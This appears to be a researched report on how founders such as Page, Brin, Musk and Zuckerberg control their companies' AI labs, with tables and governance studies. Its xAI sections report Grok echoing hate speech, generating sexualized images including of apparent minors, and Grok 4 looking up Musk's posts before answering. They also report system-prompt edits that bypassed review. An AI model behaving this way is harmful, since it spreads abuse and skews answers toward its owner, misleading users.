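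DeepMind's leaders also wanted a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years and had considered a structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In April 2021, DeepMind's managers told staff that Google had ended the talks and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the lab's work.

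DeepMind had little bargaining power because it relied on Google for money and computers. In 2019 Google had waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Page and Brin had given up their executive posts in December 2019, so Pichai was in charge when the talks ended. But the outcome also preserved the founders' power, because control of Alphabet's votes might no longer have determined who ran an independent DeepMind.

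The promise about military use has not held for the lab's current models. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, despite protests from hundreds of employees.

### From Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu

In April 2023 Pichai combined DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the change would speed up progress and make AI development safer. Hassabis later gave a more practical reason in an interview, which was that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Pichai later moved the Gemini app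 team into the lab too, announcing the move in Google's *The AI opportunity*.

Hassabis began handing the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project started in 2023, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). In June 2025 Pichai gave one of them, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new title of chief AI architect, reporting directly to him, according to *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (Reuters, 2025). Kavukcuoglu, who was also DeepMind's chief technology officer, moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Four of Cai's sources said he then became the central figure in shaping Gemini while other leaders at the lab lost influence.

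The August 2026 reorganization made this official. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice president, with responsibilities that include frontier research and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to 9to5Google (2026). A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the lab's major decisions. Hassabis, now the lab's chair, planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

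Observers disagreed about why Hassabis stepped back, Constantin (2026) wrote the next day in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Hassabis told staff that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence and that power was moving to Mountain View, which Google denied. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers argued that little had changed, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year.

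The lab's loss of independence is better documented. At a meeting on August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. The lab also no longer has its own chief executive. Leaders of Google's cloud business, which competes with the lab for the company's scarce AI chips, expected the changes to reduce friction with the lab.

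Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left on the day of the reorganization to start his own company, in which Alphabet invested. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company would leave more room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Google's founders have said since 2004 that their votes protect the company from this kind of financial pressure, but that protection was evidently not enough to keep Dean.

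### The founders' part since ChatGPT

When Page and Brin stepped down in December 2019, they compared themselves to proud parents, "offering advice and love, but not daily nagging". OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later, and in January 2023 The New York Times reported that Pichai had invited both founders to several meetings, where they reviewed Google's AI strategy and approved plans to add chatbot features to its search engine. Pichai did not need their approval, so "approved" may mean only that they liked the plans.

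By 2023 Brin was back in the office three or four days a week, holding weekly discussions of new research and taking part in some hiring decisions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*. He has no executive post, but Alphabet counts both founders as employees and pays each a salary of $1 a year.

In February 2025 Brin wrote to the staff working on Gemini that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity, and urged them to use Google's own AI to write code. Google kept its official rule of three days a week in the office.

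Brin also clashed with colleagues because staff were not using Gemini for coding. According to ArnoldIT's blog post *Can Sergey Brin Manage?* (2025), he eventually told Pichai that he couldn't deal with these people and that Pichai would have to. The story suggests that Brin, even with a quarter of the votes, could not get his way with the staff and had to ask the chief executive to give the order, though the post credits his super-voting shares for the result.

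Brin's involvement grew in 2026 as Gemini fell behind. At a meeting with hundreds of employees in April, he urged the lab to move faster, according to Cai. One of Cai's sources said that Brin had used his implicit power as a co-founder to push resources toward particular areas, including AI that improves itself. Another said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu.

Each of those claims comes from a single anonymous source, and Google declined to answer Cai's questions about Brin. Business Insider similarly reported in September that Brin's influence had grown partly because he could cut through bureaucracy and secure resources. An engineer who described Brin to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on" said he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View.

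Much less is known about Page. Hassabis said in February 2026 that Page was involved in "more strategic ways" while Brin was programming, but the two men control the company Hassabis worked for, so he was unlikely to say anything unflattering. The Information reported in March 2025 that Page was also building his own company, Dynatomics, which uses AI to design products for factories to make. Late that year he moved several of his companies out of California, ahead of the proposed wealth tax.

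Alphabet's dealings with the founders' businesses are small compared with those among Musk's companies. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, Alphabet charged Brin's airship company $8.4 million for hangar space and paid $1.6 million to keep its aircraft in a hangar that the founders partly own. Alphabet lists no deal that moved chips or AI researchers to either founder.

### Votes, office and influence

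| Episode | What the founders relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | Page's office as chief executive | Google bought the lab |
| Review of chatbot plans, 2022 | Influence, at Pichai's invitation | Google went ahead with the plans |
| Executive Committee, 2025 | Formal power | No meetings |
| Brin's memo on working hours, 2025 | Influence | Office rule unchanged |
| Dispute over using Gemini for coding | Influence, then Pichai's authority | Staff began using it |
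| Shareholder proposals on AI, 2026 | Votes | Defeated, as they would have been anyway |
| Push for self-improving AI, 2026 | Influence | Some resources reportedly moved |

The founders' clearest joint use of their votes against other shareholders was the creation of non-voting stock in 2012, which had nothing to do with AI. In AI, Brin's influence has mattered much more than his votes. Page has more votes than Brin but appears far less in accounts of Gemini, so votes alone do not explain who has influence. Brin's daily presence and technical knowledge probably matter more.

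Brin's influence may still depend on his votes. A retired engineer with his skills and no stock could attend the same meetings, but managers would find it easier to refuse his requests for chips. Nobody outside the company can tell how much influence Brin would keep if he sold his shares.

The reorganization is hard to attribute to Brin for a similar reason. He wanted the lab to concentrate on Gemini, and Pichai promoted the man Brin reportedly favored. But Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and was behind on coding, so a chief executive with no founders to please might have made the same change.

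### Control that nobody uses

An unused majority can amount to command if people change their behavior because they know it exists. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a rule of anticipated reactions, under which people adjust their actions to what they expect the powerful to accept, without being ordered to. Pichai knows that the founders could together replace the directors who employ him. If he plans around their wishes, they shape Google's AI without casting a vote, so the absence of recorded votes is weak evidence that they don't command it.

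Cases in which managers or staff went against a founder's known wishes would count against this idea. The only two, the unchanged office rule and the resistance to using Gemini for coding, are minor. Page is not known to have taken Brin's side in either, so they show only that one founder's wishes are not binding.

The founders' joint majority gives them power over who commands Google's AI but not direct command of it, and using that power would take time. Alphabet has warned investors that its shareholders cannot act by written consent, so the founders would need a shareholder meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice under Delaware law. They could act faster through the board, but dismissing Pichai there would take six of ten votes, including at least four from independent directors.

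The founders have come back twice, in 2022 and 2026, because Google was falling behind competitors, and both times their influence was enough without a vote. They would be more likely to use their votes if Pichai refused something they both wanted, such as moving most of Google's chips to self-improving AI or pausing work on it. It is unclear whether they would agree on either. Brin has pressed for speed. The best-known account of Page's views comes from Musk, who has said that Page dismissed his fears about superintelligence and called him a "speciesist" for favoring humans. Musk competes with Google, and Page has not given his own version in detail.

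The founders will have to take a position when Pichai leaves. A committee of independent directors reviews possible successors, but Alphabet's policy is that the whole board should take part in the main decisions. Page and Brin would have two of the ten votes on the next chief executive, and the directors casting most of the other votes would know that the founders could together vote them out at the next annual meeting.

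## From a shareholder vote to an instruction to an AI system

Page and Brin have enough votes to replace Alphabet's board, but a new board could not rewrite Gemini's instructions itself. Founders who hold only votes have to work through directors, a chief executive, the head of the AI lab and the engineers who can log in to its systems, and any of them may refuse. Zuckerberg and Musk are already chief executives, so they can give an order about an AI model without a shareholder vote or a board decision.

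| Link | What the founder needs | Who could refuse, delay or disclose | If the founder is chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote or written consent | More than half the votes | A court can delay some votes, and the company must publish the result | Unnecessary for an order |
| Board decision | A majority of the directors | Directors can refuse or resign | Unnecessary, except for matters such as issuing stock |
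| Officer's order | A chief executive who agrees | The chief executive can refuse and risk dismissal | The founder gives the order |
| Head of the AI lab | A lab head who passes the order on | The lab head can argue, stall or leave | The founder can go straight to the engineers |
| Engineers | Someone with access to the compute, weights or instructions | Engineers can refuse, leak or resign | Still needed |
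| Model | Training and instructions that have the intended effect | Nobody, but the result may differ from the order | Still needed |

Zuckerberg and Musk can skip the steps that outsiders would see. American securities rules give a listed company four business days to report a change of director or chief executive, so if Google's founders replaced either to get their way, staff and the press would quickly learn of it. A company generally doesn't have to announce that its chief executive has told engineers to change how a chatbot answers.

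An engineer who objects has some legal protection. Since January 2026 a California law has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. The law does not protect staff who refuse an order, and it probably would not cover someone who objected to a chatbot's political slant.

How many people a founder needs to carry out an order depends on what the order is. Training a large model takes months and many specialists. But its standing instructions, called the system prompt, are ordinary text that one employee with access can change in minutes. xAI says employees made such changes twice in 2025 without permission.

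### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's publicly visible instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this, according to Fortune (2025). He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. eWeek adds that xAI's code reviewers missed the change. Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help".

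If that account is right, the chatbot briefly shielded Musk from criticism even though he gave no order. The employee guessed what would please him, which is an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

The second change came on May 14, 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X, often to unrelated questions. xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized modification telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the person had bypassed the company's review process for such changes. xAI did not name the employee. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims himself, so the change again matched his views. An employee may have been trying to please him, or xAI may have been covering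 for an order, and nothing made public so far rules out either.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by promising checks to stop employees from changing them alone. The checks constrain employees more than they constrain Musk, because the reviewers work for him. Publication is a better safeguard against him, since anyone can read a new line in the instructions. But it reveals nothing about a change made through training.

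### The fixes Musk asked for

Musk also publicly demanded changes himself. In June 2025, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had answered that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 6, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

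The New York Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions, written by a research center at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok running xAI's instructions from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without neutral statistics. The July version answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

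By July 11 the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, which answered the same questions much more neutrally, much like ChatGPT and Gemini. So a few lines of instructions gave the public Grok most of its slant, but they could not move every answer the way Musk wanted. Going further would mean retraining the model, which Musk proposed in June 2025 when he said xAI would use Grok to rewrite its own training material.

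Another of Grok's answers changed even faster. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered that the threat was misinformation and disinformation. Musk wrote that he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his longstanding concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

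Fortune (2025) cautioned in July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. He fairly clearly drove the overnight fix, because he announced it before it happened. His wording doesn't show whether he edited the instructions himself or told an engineer to do it, but the difference hardly matters for a chief executive.

### July 2025: old instructions and a search for Musk's views

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI released an update that accidentally gave Grok discarded instructions. The update ran for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. During that time Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk attributed this to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts".

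xAI investigated by removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the posts. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it blamed three lines. They told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result Grok echoed the hate speech of the users it was replying to.

The line about political incorrectness, which xAI had added before July 6 after Musk's complaint, is not one of those three. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that the Hitler posts came a few days after xAI added it, and The Decoder also links the two. xAI tested its own product and had a reason to prefer an accidental cause, but its explanation is specific and fits the 16-hour window. Both changes may have contributed. xAI withdrew the line after the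 posts and brought it back on July 15, so it evidently still wanted Grok to answer that way.

The same week, people using the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Willison describes paying for an account and asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found nothing in Grok's instructions telling it to do this.

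xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, knowing that xAI had built it, looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line requiring Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It acknowledged that consulting Musk's views was wrong for an AI meant to seek the truth, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

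According to that account, nobody at xAI wanted the searches, and they embarrassed the company. A founder's opinions can therefore affect a model's answers without anyone ordering it, because the model has learned who owns it. This influence would be harder to detect if users could not see the model's searches.

### Looser limits on sexual images

xAI took months to relax Grok's limits on sexual material, and many employees were involved. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reconstruct the process in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, using documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees. In spring 2025 xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual content. Musk left his government post that May and became a constant presence at the office, where he promoted a new measure of success called "user active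 seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok.

Until then, xAI had told reviewers to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer that rule had changed. A person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nude images, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone. xAI also released Ani, an animated companion instructed to be jealous, demand "undivided adoration" and talk explicitly.

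Few people were in a position to object. xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could make illegal images of children or celebrities, but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving, and that month xAI added image editing to X for every user.

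The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days from December 29, of which 23,000 appeared to show children. On January 14, 2026, X announced restrictions on undressing images of real people (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). Two days later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI stop producing such images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The Washington Post (Siddiqui et al.) found that American users could still make them in the Grok app after X's announcement.

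No published document shows Musk ordering staff to let people use Grok to undress strangers in images, and the evidence about him comes from people who worked at xAI or knew him. A former employee said Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Ashley St. Clair, a writer in a custody dispute with Musk, said he often showed her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for blunt and unconcerned with what others think. She has reasons to speak against him, but her description matches the changes he demanded in public.

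Musk said that he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok, that it refuses illegal requests, and that xAI fixes the problem when someone tricks Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI unit blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, who sued the companies on November 23, 2026, argue that weak safeguards were a business decision. Virginia cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and not to take words like "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor.

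New Mexico filed a similar suit on December 1 and named Musk as a defendant (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that employees, testers and users warned him and xAI, and that management dismissed or ignored the warnings (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). No court has tested the allegations. If the case proceeds, the state could demand Musk's messages to his engineers.

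| Episode | What Musk asked for | What staff did unasked | What the model did that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sources, February 2025 | Nothing, according to xAI | One employee added the instruction | Nothing known |
| South Africa, May 2025 | No known order | One employee bypassed review, according to xAI | Raised the subject in unrelated replies |
| Political answers, summer 2025 | Fixes to answers he disliked | Nothing known | Moved left on about a third of questions |
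| Hitler posts, July 2025 | No known order | An update revived old instructions by mistake | Echoed users' hate speech |
| Searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | No known order | Nothing known | Looked up his posts before answering |
| Sexual images, 2025 to January 2026 | More engagement and, former staff say, fewer limits | Unclear | Illegal images, which xAI blames on misuse |

### Zuckerberg and Meta's chatbot rules

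Court filings contain more direct evidence of a decision by Zuckerberg. Reuters reported in January 2026 that New Mexico had put internal Meta documents into the court record in a child safety lawsuit brought by its attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Some of the documents concern chatbots that play characters, including romantic partners. Early in 2024, Meta's child safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that minors could use. According to notes from a meeting that February, Zuckerberg thought the rules should be less restrictive than the staff had proposed, though he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of generative AI had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

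Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively to mislead. It said that, according to the record, Zuckerberg directed that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not be able to make romantic characters under 18. Meta's reply does not contradict the notes, because Zuckerberg did set a limit, but a looser one than his safety staff wanted.

This required no vote or board meeting. The staff sent the chief executive a proposal, he replied with a different decision, and the heads of the AI group carried it out. The written objections did not stop him, but they gave the state evidence two years later.

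Publicity changed Meta's policy faster than internal objections did. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's written standards for chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called those passages a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Faisal notes that a jury has since found that Meta willfully violated New Mexico's consumer protection law, in a trial mostly about its social networks.

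### Google's staff and military work

Employees have forced a company to give up an AI project at least once. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google software to identify objects in drone video, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

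Page was then Alphabet's chief executive and Brin its president. The New York Times reported that Brin told a company meeting he understood the controversy but thought it better for peace if militaries worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defense contractors. If that report is accurate, the staff prevailed over founders who held both voting control and the top executive posts, at least one of whom saw merit in the work.

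Google removed the weapons pledge on February 4, 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. The Financial Times reported that April that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, partly over the change, and that at least five had resigned. Google did not restore the pledge, and a year later it made a classified deal with the Pentagon despite staff protests.

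In 2018 Google could drop Maven, a single contract, without changing its plans. By 2025 its competitors were selling AI to the military too. Google had also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Protesting was less risky in 2018, when engineers who objected could expect colleagues to join them.

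### The departure of xAI's co-founders

Musk recruited eleven co-founders to build xAI. All of them had left by March 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). They included Babuschkin, who had explained the February 2025 instruction; Manuel Kroiss, who led the first and largest stage of training; and Guodong Zhang, who oversaw image generation.

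The departures did not change xAI's goals. After two co-founders left in February 2026, Musk divided the company into four groups, covering Grok's chat and voice products, coding, video and Macrohard (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). When Zhang left a month later, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). Musk also initiated the biggest change of direction since then, toward renting out chips.

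Former employees gave several reasons for leaving, including Grok's sexual content, its lack of safety standards and its failure to overtake competitors. One told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Some used the money they made from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies. They left one at a time and never publicly made a joint demand, so their departures don't show whether Musk would have yielded to one. The departures probably slowed him down, since he had to rebuild the lab without the people who had designed it.

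Objecting from inside the company seems to have achieved no more. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He sued in June 2026, alleging that his efforts to put guardrails on Grok had made him a target (Reuters, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026). If he is right, xAI fired him for trying to raise concerns internally, which is the only way an employee can object short of quitting or going public.

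### OpenAI's failed dismissal

At OpenAI, staff did act together, and they defeated a board that had full legal authority. The directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By November 22, Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

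Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's compute. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal in doubt. The directors gave little explanation for removing him and had no successor ready who could hold the lab together.

OpenAI's case is a warning for Page and Brin in particular. If they had the board dismiss Pichai, or had a new chief executive dismiss Kavukcuoglu, researchers could follow him to a competitor, and the founders' votes would not get them back. Alphabet could probably withstand such departures better than OpenAI, because it owns its data centers and doesn't depend on an outside investor.

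The OpenAI case offers much less hope to anyone who wants Meta's or SpaceX's staff to restrain a founder. OpenAI's staff rallied behind their chief executive, but at Meta and SpaceX the chief executive is the founder. Employees would have to threaten to leave over something he had ordered, with no ousted leader to bring back and perhaps at a cost to their own stock. They would also need an employer ready to hire hundreds of people at once and give them compute. This check would weaken further if AI did more of the staff's work.

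### Votes without an office

A founder whose only power is voting control can still replace people until one of them obeys. President Richard Nixon did something similar in October 1973, when he wanted the special prosecutor investigating him dismissed. His attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused to do it and lost their posts that evening. Within hours, the next official in line, Robert Bork, had carried out the order, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

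Page and Brin would need longer, because they would have to replace directors as well as Pichai, then find a successor whom Kavukcuoglu, or whoever replaced him, would follow. Google employees could see this happening and decide whether to stay. Brin can act faster through his personal influence, but managers can refuse him.

Like any chief executive, Zuckerberg and Musk can order a same-day change to a model's instructions. Their voting control makes the order harder to resist, because if an employee objected, the board could not overrule the founder for long. The employee can still refuse, leave or go public, but none of these would stop a founder who has one other person willing to make the change.

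## Arguments and evidence for and against founder control

Supporters of founder control consider it an advantage that investors cannot stop the founder. They argue that good long-term projects can look like failures for years, and that a founder whom investors could dismiss would drop them too early. Critics reply that the same control also protects a founder who is wrong.

### The founders' own reasons

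Page argued for founder control in Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*. He told the company's first public investors that they would share fully in its profits but have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions". He promised to ignore quarterly targets, plan three to five years ahead and fund risky projects, such as ones with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars.

Beyond profit, he also wrote that Google had a responsibility to the world because people need free and unbiased information, and that super-voting shares would help it meet that responsibility. He admitted that academic studies disagreed about whether such shares lowered a company's stock price.

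His examples were newspaper companies, including The Washington Post and Dow Jones, whose owners had used the same structure to protect serious reporting. Dow Jones's controlling family sold it to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007, and The Washington Post's owners sold the newspaper to Jeff Bezos in 2013. The structure protected those newspapers from outsiders only as long as the families wanted to keep control.

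Musk's stated reason for controlling SpaceX is Mars. "I need to make sure SpaceX stays focused on making life multiplanetary," he wrote in May 2026, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Explains Why the SpaceX Board Must Be Powerless*. He gave the same reason in an interview that July and said the goal came first even if it depressed short-term profits, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He did not mention AI in either explanation, though it accounts for most of SpaceX's capital spending.

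Musk has given an AI-related reason for wanting more voting power only at Tesla, where he lacks a majority. In January 2024 he said he wanted to be "an effective steward of very powerful technology", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains why he wants 25% voting share at Tesla*. On an investor call in October 2025 he worried that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted, and he asked for "not control but a strong influence" over it (Electrek, 2025). Three months earlier he had repeated that Tesla should still be able to throw him out if he went "crazy", as Gerut (2025) reported in *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla*.

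### Protecting a vision that outsiders cannot judge

The law professors Goshen and Hamdani developed the best-known theory behind these claims in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They define a vision as any business strategy that the entrepreneur genuinely believes will earn an above-market return. Outsiders may be unable to see why it would work, so if they could overrule the entrepreneur, they might stop it before it paid off. If it succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their stock. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that the law should protect both the controller's right to pursue the vision and the other shareholders' right not to be cheated.

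The theory covers less than the founders have claimed. Its definition would exclude a Mars colony that never earned an above-market return, unless Musk genuinely believed that it would. It would also exclude Page's responsibility to the world. The article treats self-dealing and midstream changes, meaning changes to the rules after investors have bought in, as matters of minority protection. Meta's 2026 plan for non-voting stock is a midstream change.

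In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026), the business professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and his co-author Steven Tian defend super-voting shares by arguing that critics misread Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's classic 1932 book on the separation of ownership and control. Berle and Means feared companies with millions of scattered shareholders, where a hired manager with no stock could do as he liked. A controlling shareholder can provide the oversight these companies lack. This argument fits Alphabet fairly well, because Page and Brin can replace Pichai, but it is a poor defense of the arrangements at Meta and SpaceX, where the controlling shareholder is also the manager.

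Economic theory offers another defense of founder control. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, review models in which dual-class stock (two classes of shares with unequal votes) makes it easier to replace a founder, because a better-qualified buyer can take control with fewer shares. This would barely work at Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, where the extra votes disappear when shares are sold to an outsider. A buyer who acquired Zuckerberg's whole 13 percent stake in Meta would get about 13 percent of the votes.

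### Control that does not expire

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Kobi Kastiel made the leading argument against permanent control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted that a founder might be the best leader when a company goes public, but argued that he might not remain so as he ages and the business changes. He also bears less of the cost of his mistakes as he sells stock. Their main example was Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while courts heard disputes about his mental capacity.

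Bebchuk and Kastiel also argued that founders will keep control even when giving it up would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns a fraction a of the stock, enjoys private benefits worth B from control, and could raise the company's value by G if he gave up his extra votes. He gains from doing so only if

a × G > B

Zuckerberg owns about 13.4 percent of Meta, so he would break even on giving up control only if doing so added about $7.50 to the company's value for each dollar of private benefit he lost. If he sold all his non-voting shares under the 2026 plan, the figure would rise to about $15. For Musk, who owns about 48 percent of SpaceX, it is about $2. In a 2026 paper that Adams and Ferreira cite, Bebchuk and Kastiel warn that the danger to other investors will grow as legal constraints on controllers loosen.

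In its June 2026 letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors argued mostly on grounds of fairness to investors. It acknowledged that founder-led companies can create substantial value and did not doubt that SpaceX could raise capital. It objected that buyers of Class A shares would have little say even as their investment grew, and that SpaceX had combined unequal votes with limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals. It asked SpaceX to list with a single class of voting stock or, failing that, to limit the extra votes to seven years.

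A seven-year limit would have ended the extra votes at Google in 2011 and at Facebook in 2019, before either company built the large language models it now sells. Shareholders might have extended the extra votes, since both companies were doing well, but Page, Brin and Zuckerberg would have needed their approval.

The letter also asserted that unequal votes tend to damage shareholder value over the longer term. The evidence for that claim is mixed.

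### What happens to a company's value

Most studies measure value with Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets. A high q means investors expect the company to use those assets well.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60 percent of the votes and 40 percent of the rights to profits. In the simplest regressions, companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits and less when insiders had more votes. But founders don't choose their share structure at random, so Gompers and colleagues also tried to isolate its effect using traits companies had when they listed, such as being named after a person. The link between company value and insiders' votes then almost disappeared,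 while the link between value and their claim on profits mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this method works, because a founder's name on the company may itself affect its value.

These results suggest that a founder's small stake may do more harm than his many votes. Meta's planned non-voting shares would let Zuckerberg reduce his stake without losing votes.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, examined how insiders might benefit at other shareholders' expense. For each of 2,440 yearly observations of 503 companies from 1995 to 2003, they divided the insiders' percentage of votes by their percentage of profits. As that ratio rose, chief executives earned more, acquisitions went worse, and both cash and large investments added less to the company's value. For each one-point rise in the ratio, an extra dollar of cash was worth about 3.7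 cents less to outside shareholders, though the estimate was only marginally significant.

| | Votes | Claim on profits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average company in the study | 66.8% | 39.4% | 2.2 |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | 60.6% | 13.4% | 4.5 |
| Alphabet (Page and Brin) | 52.7% | 6.1% | 8.6 |
| SpaceX (Musk) | 82.3% | 48.4% | 1.7 |

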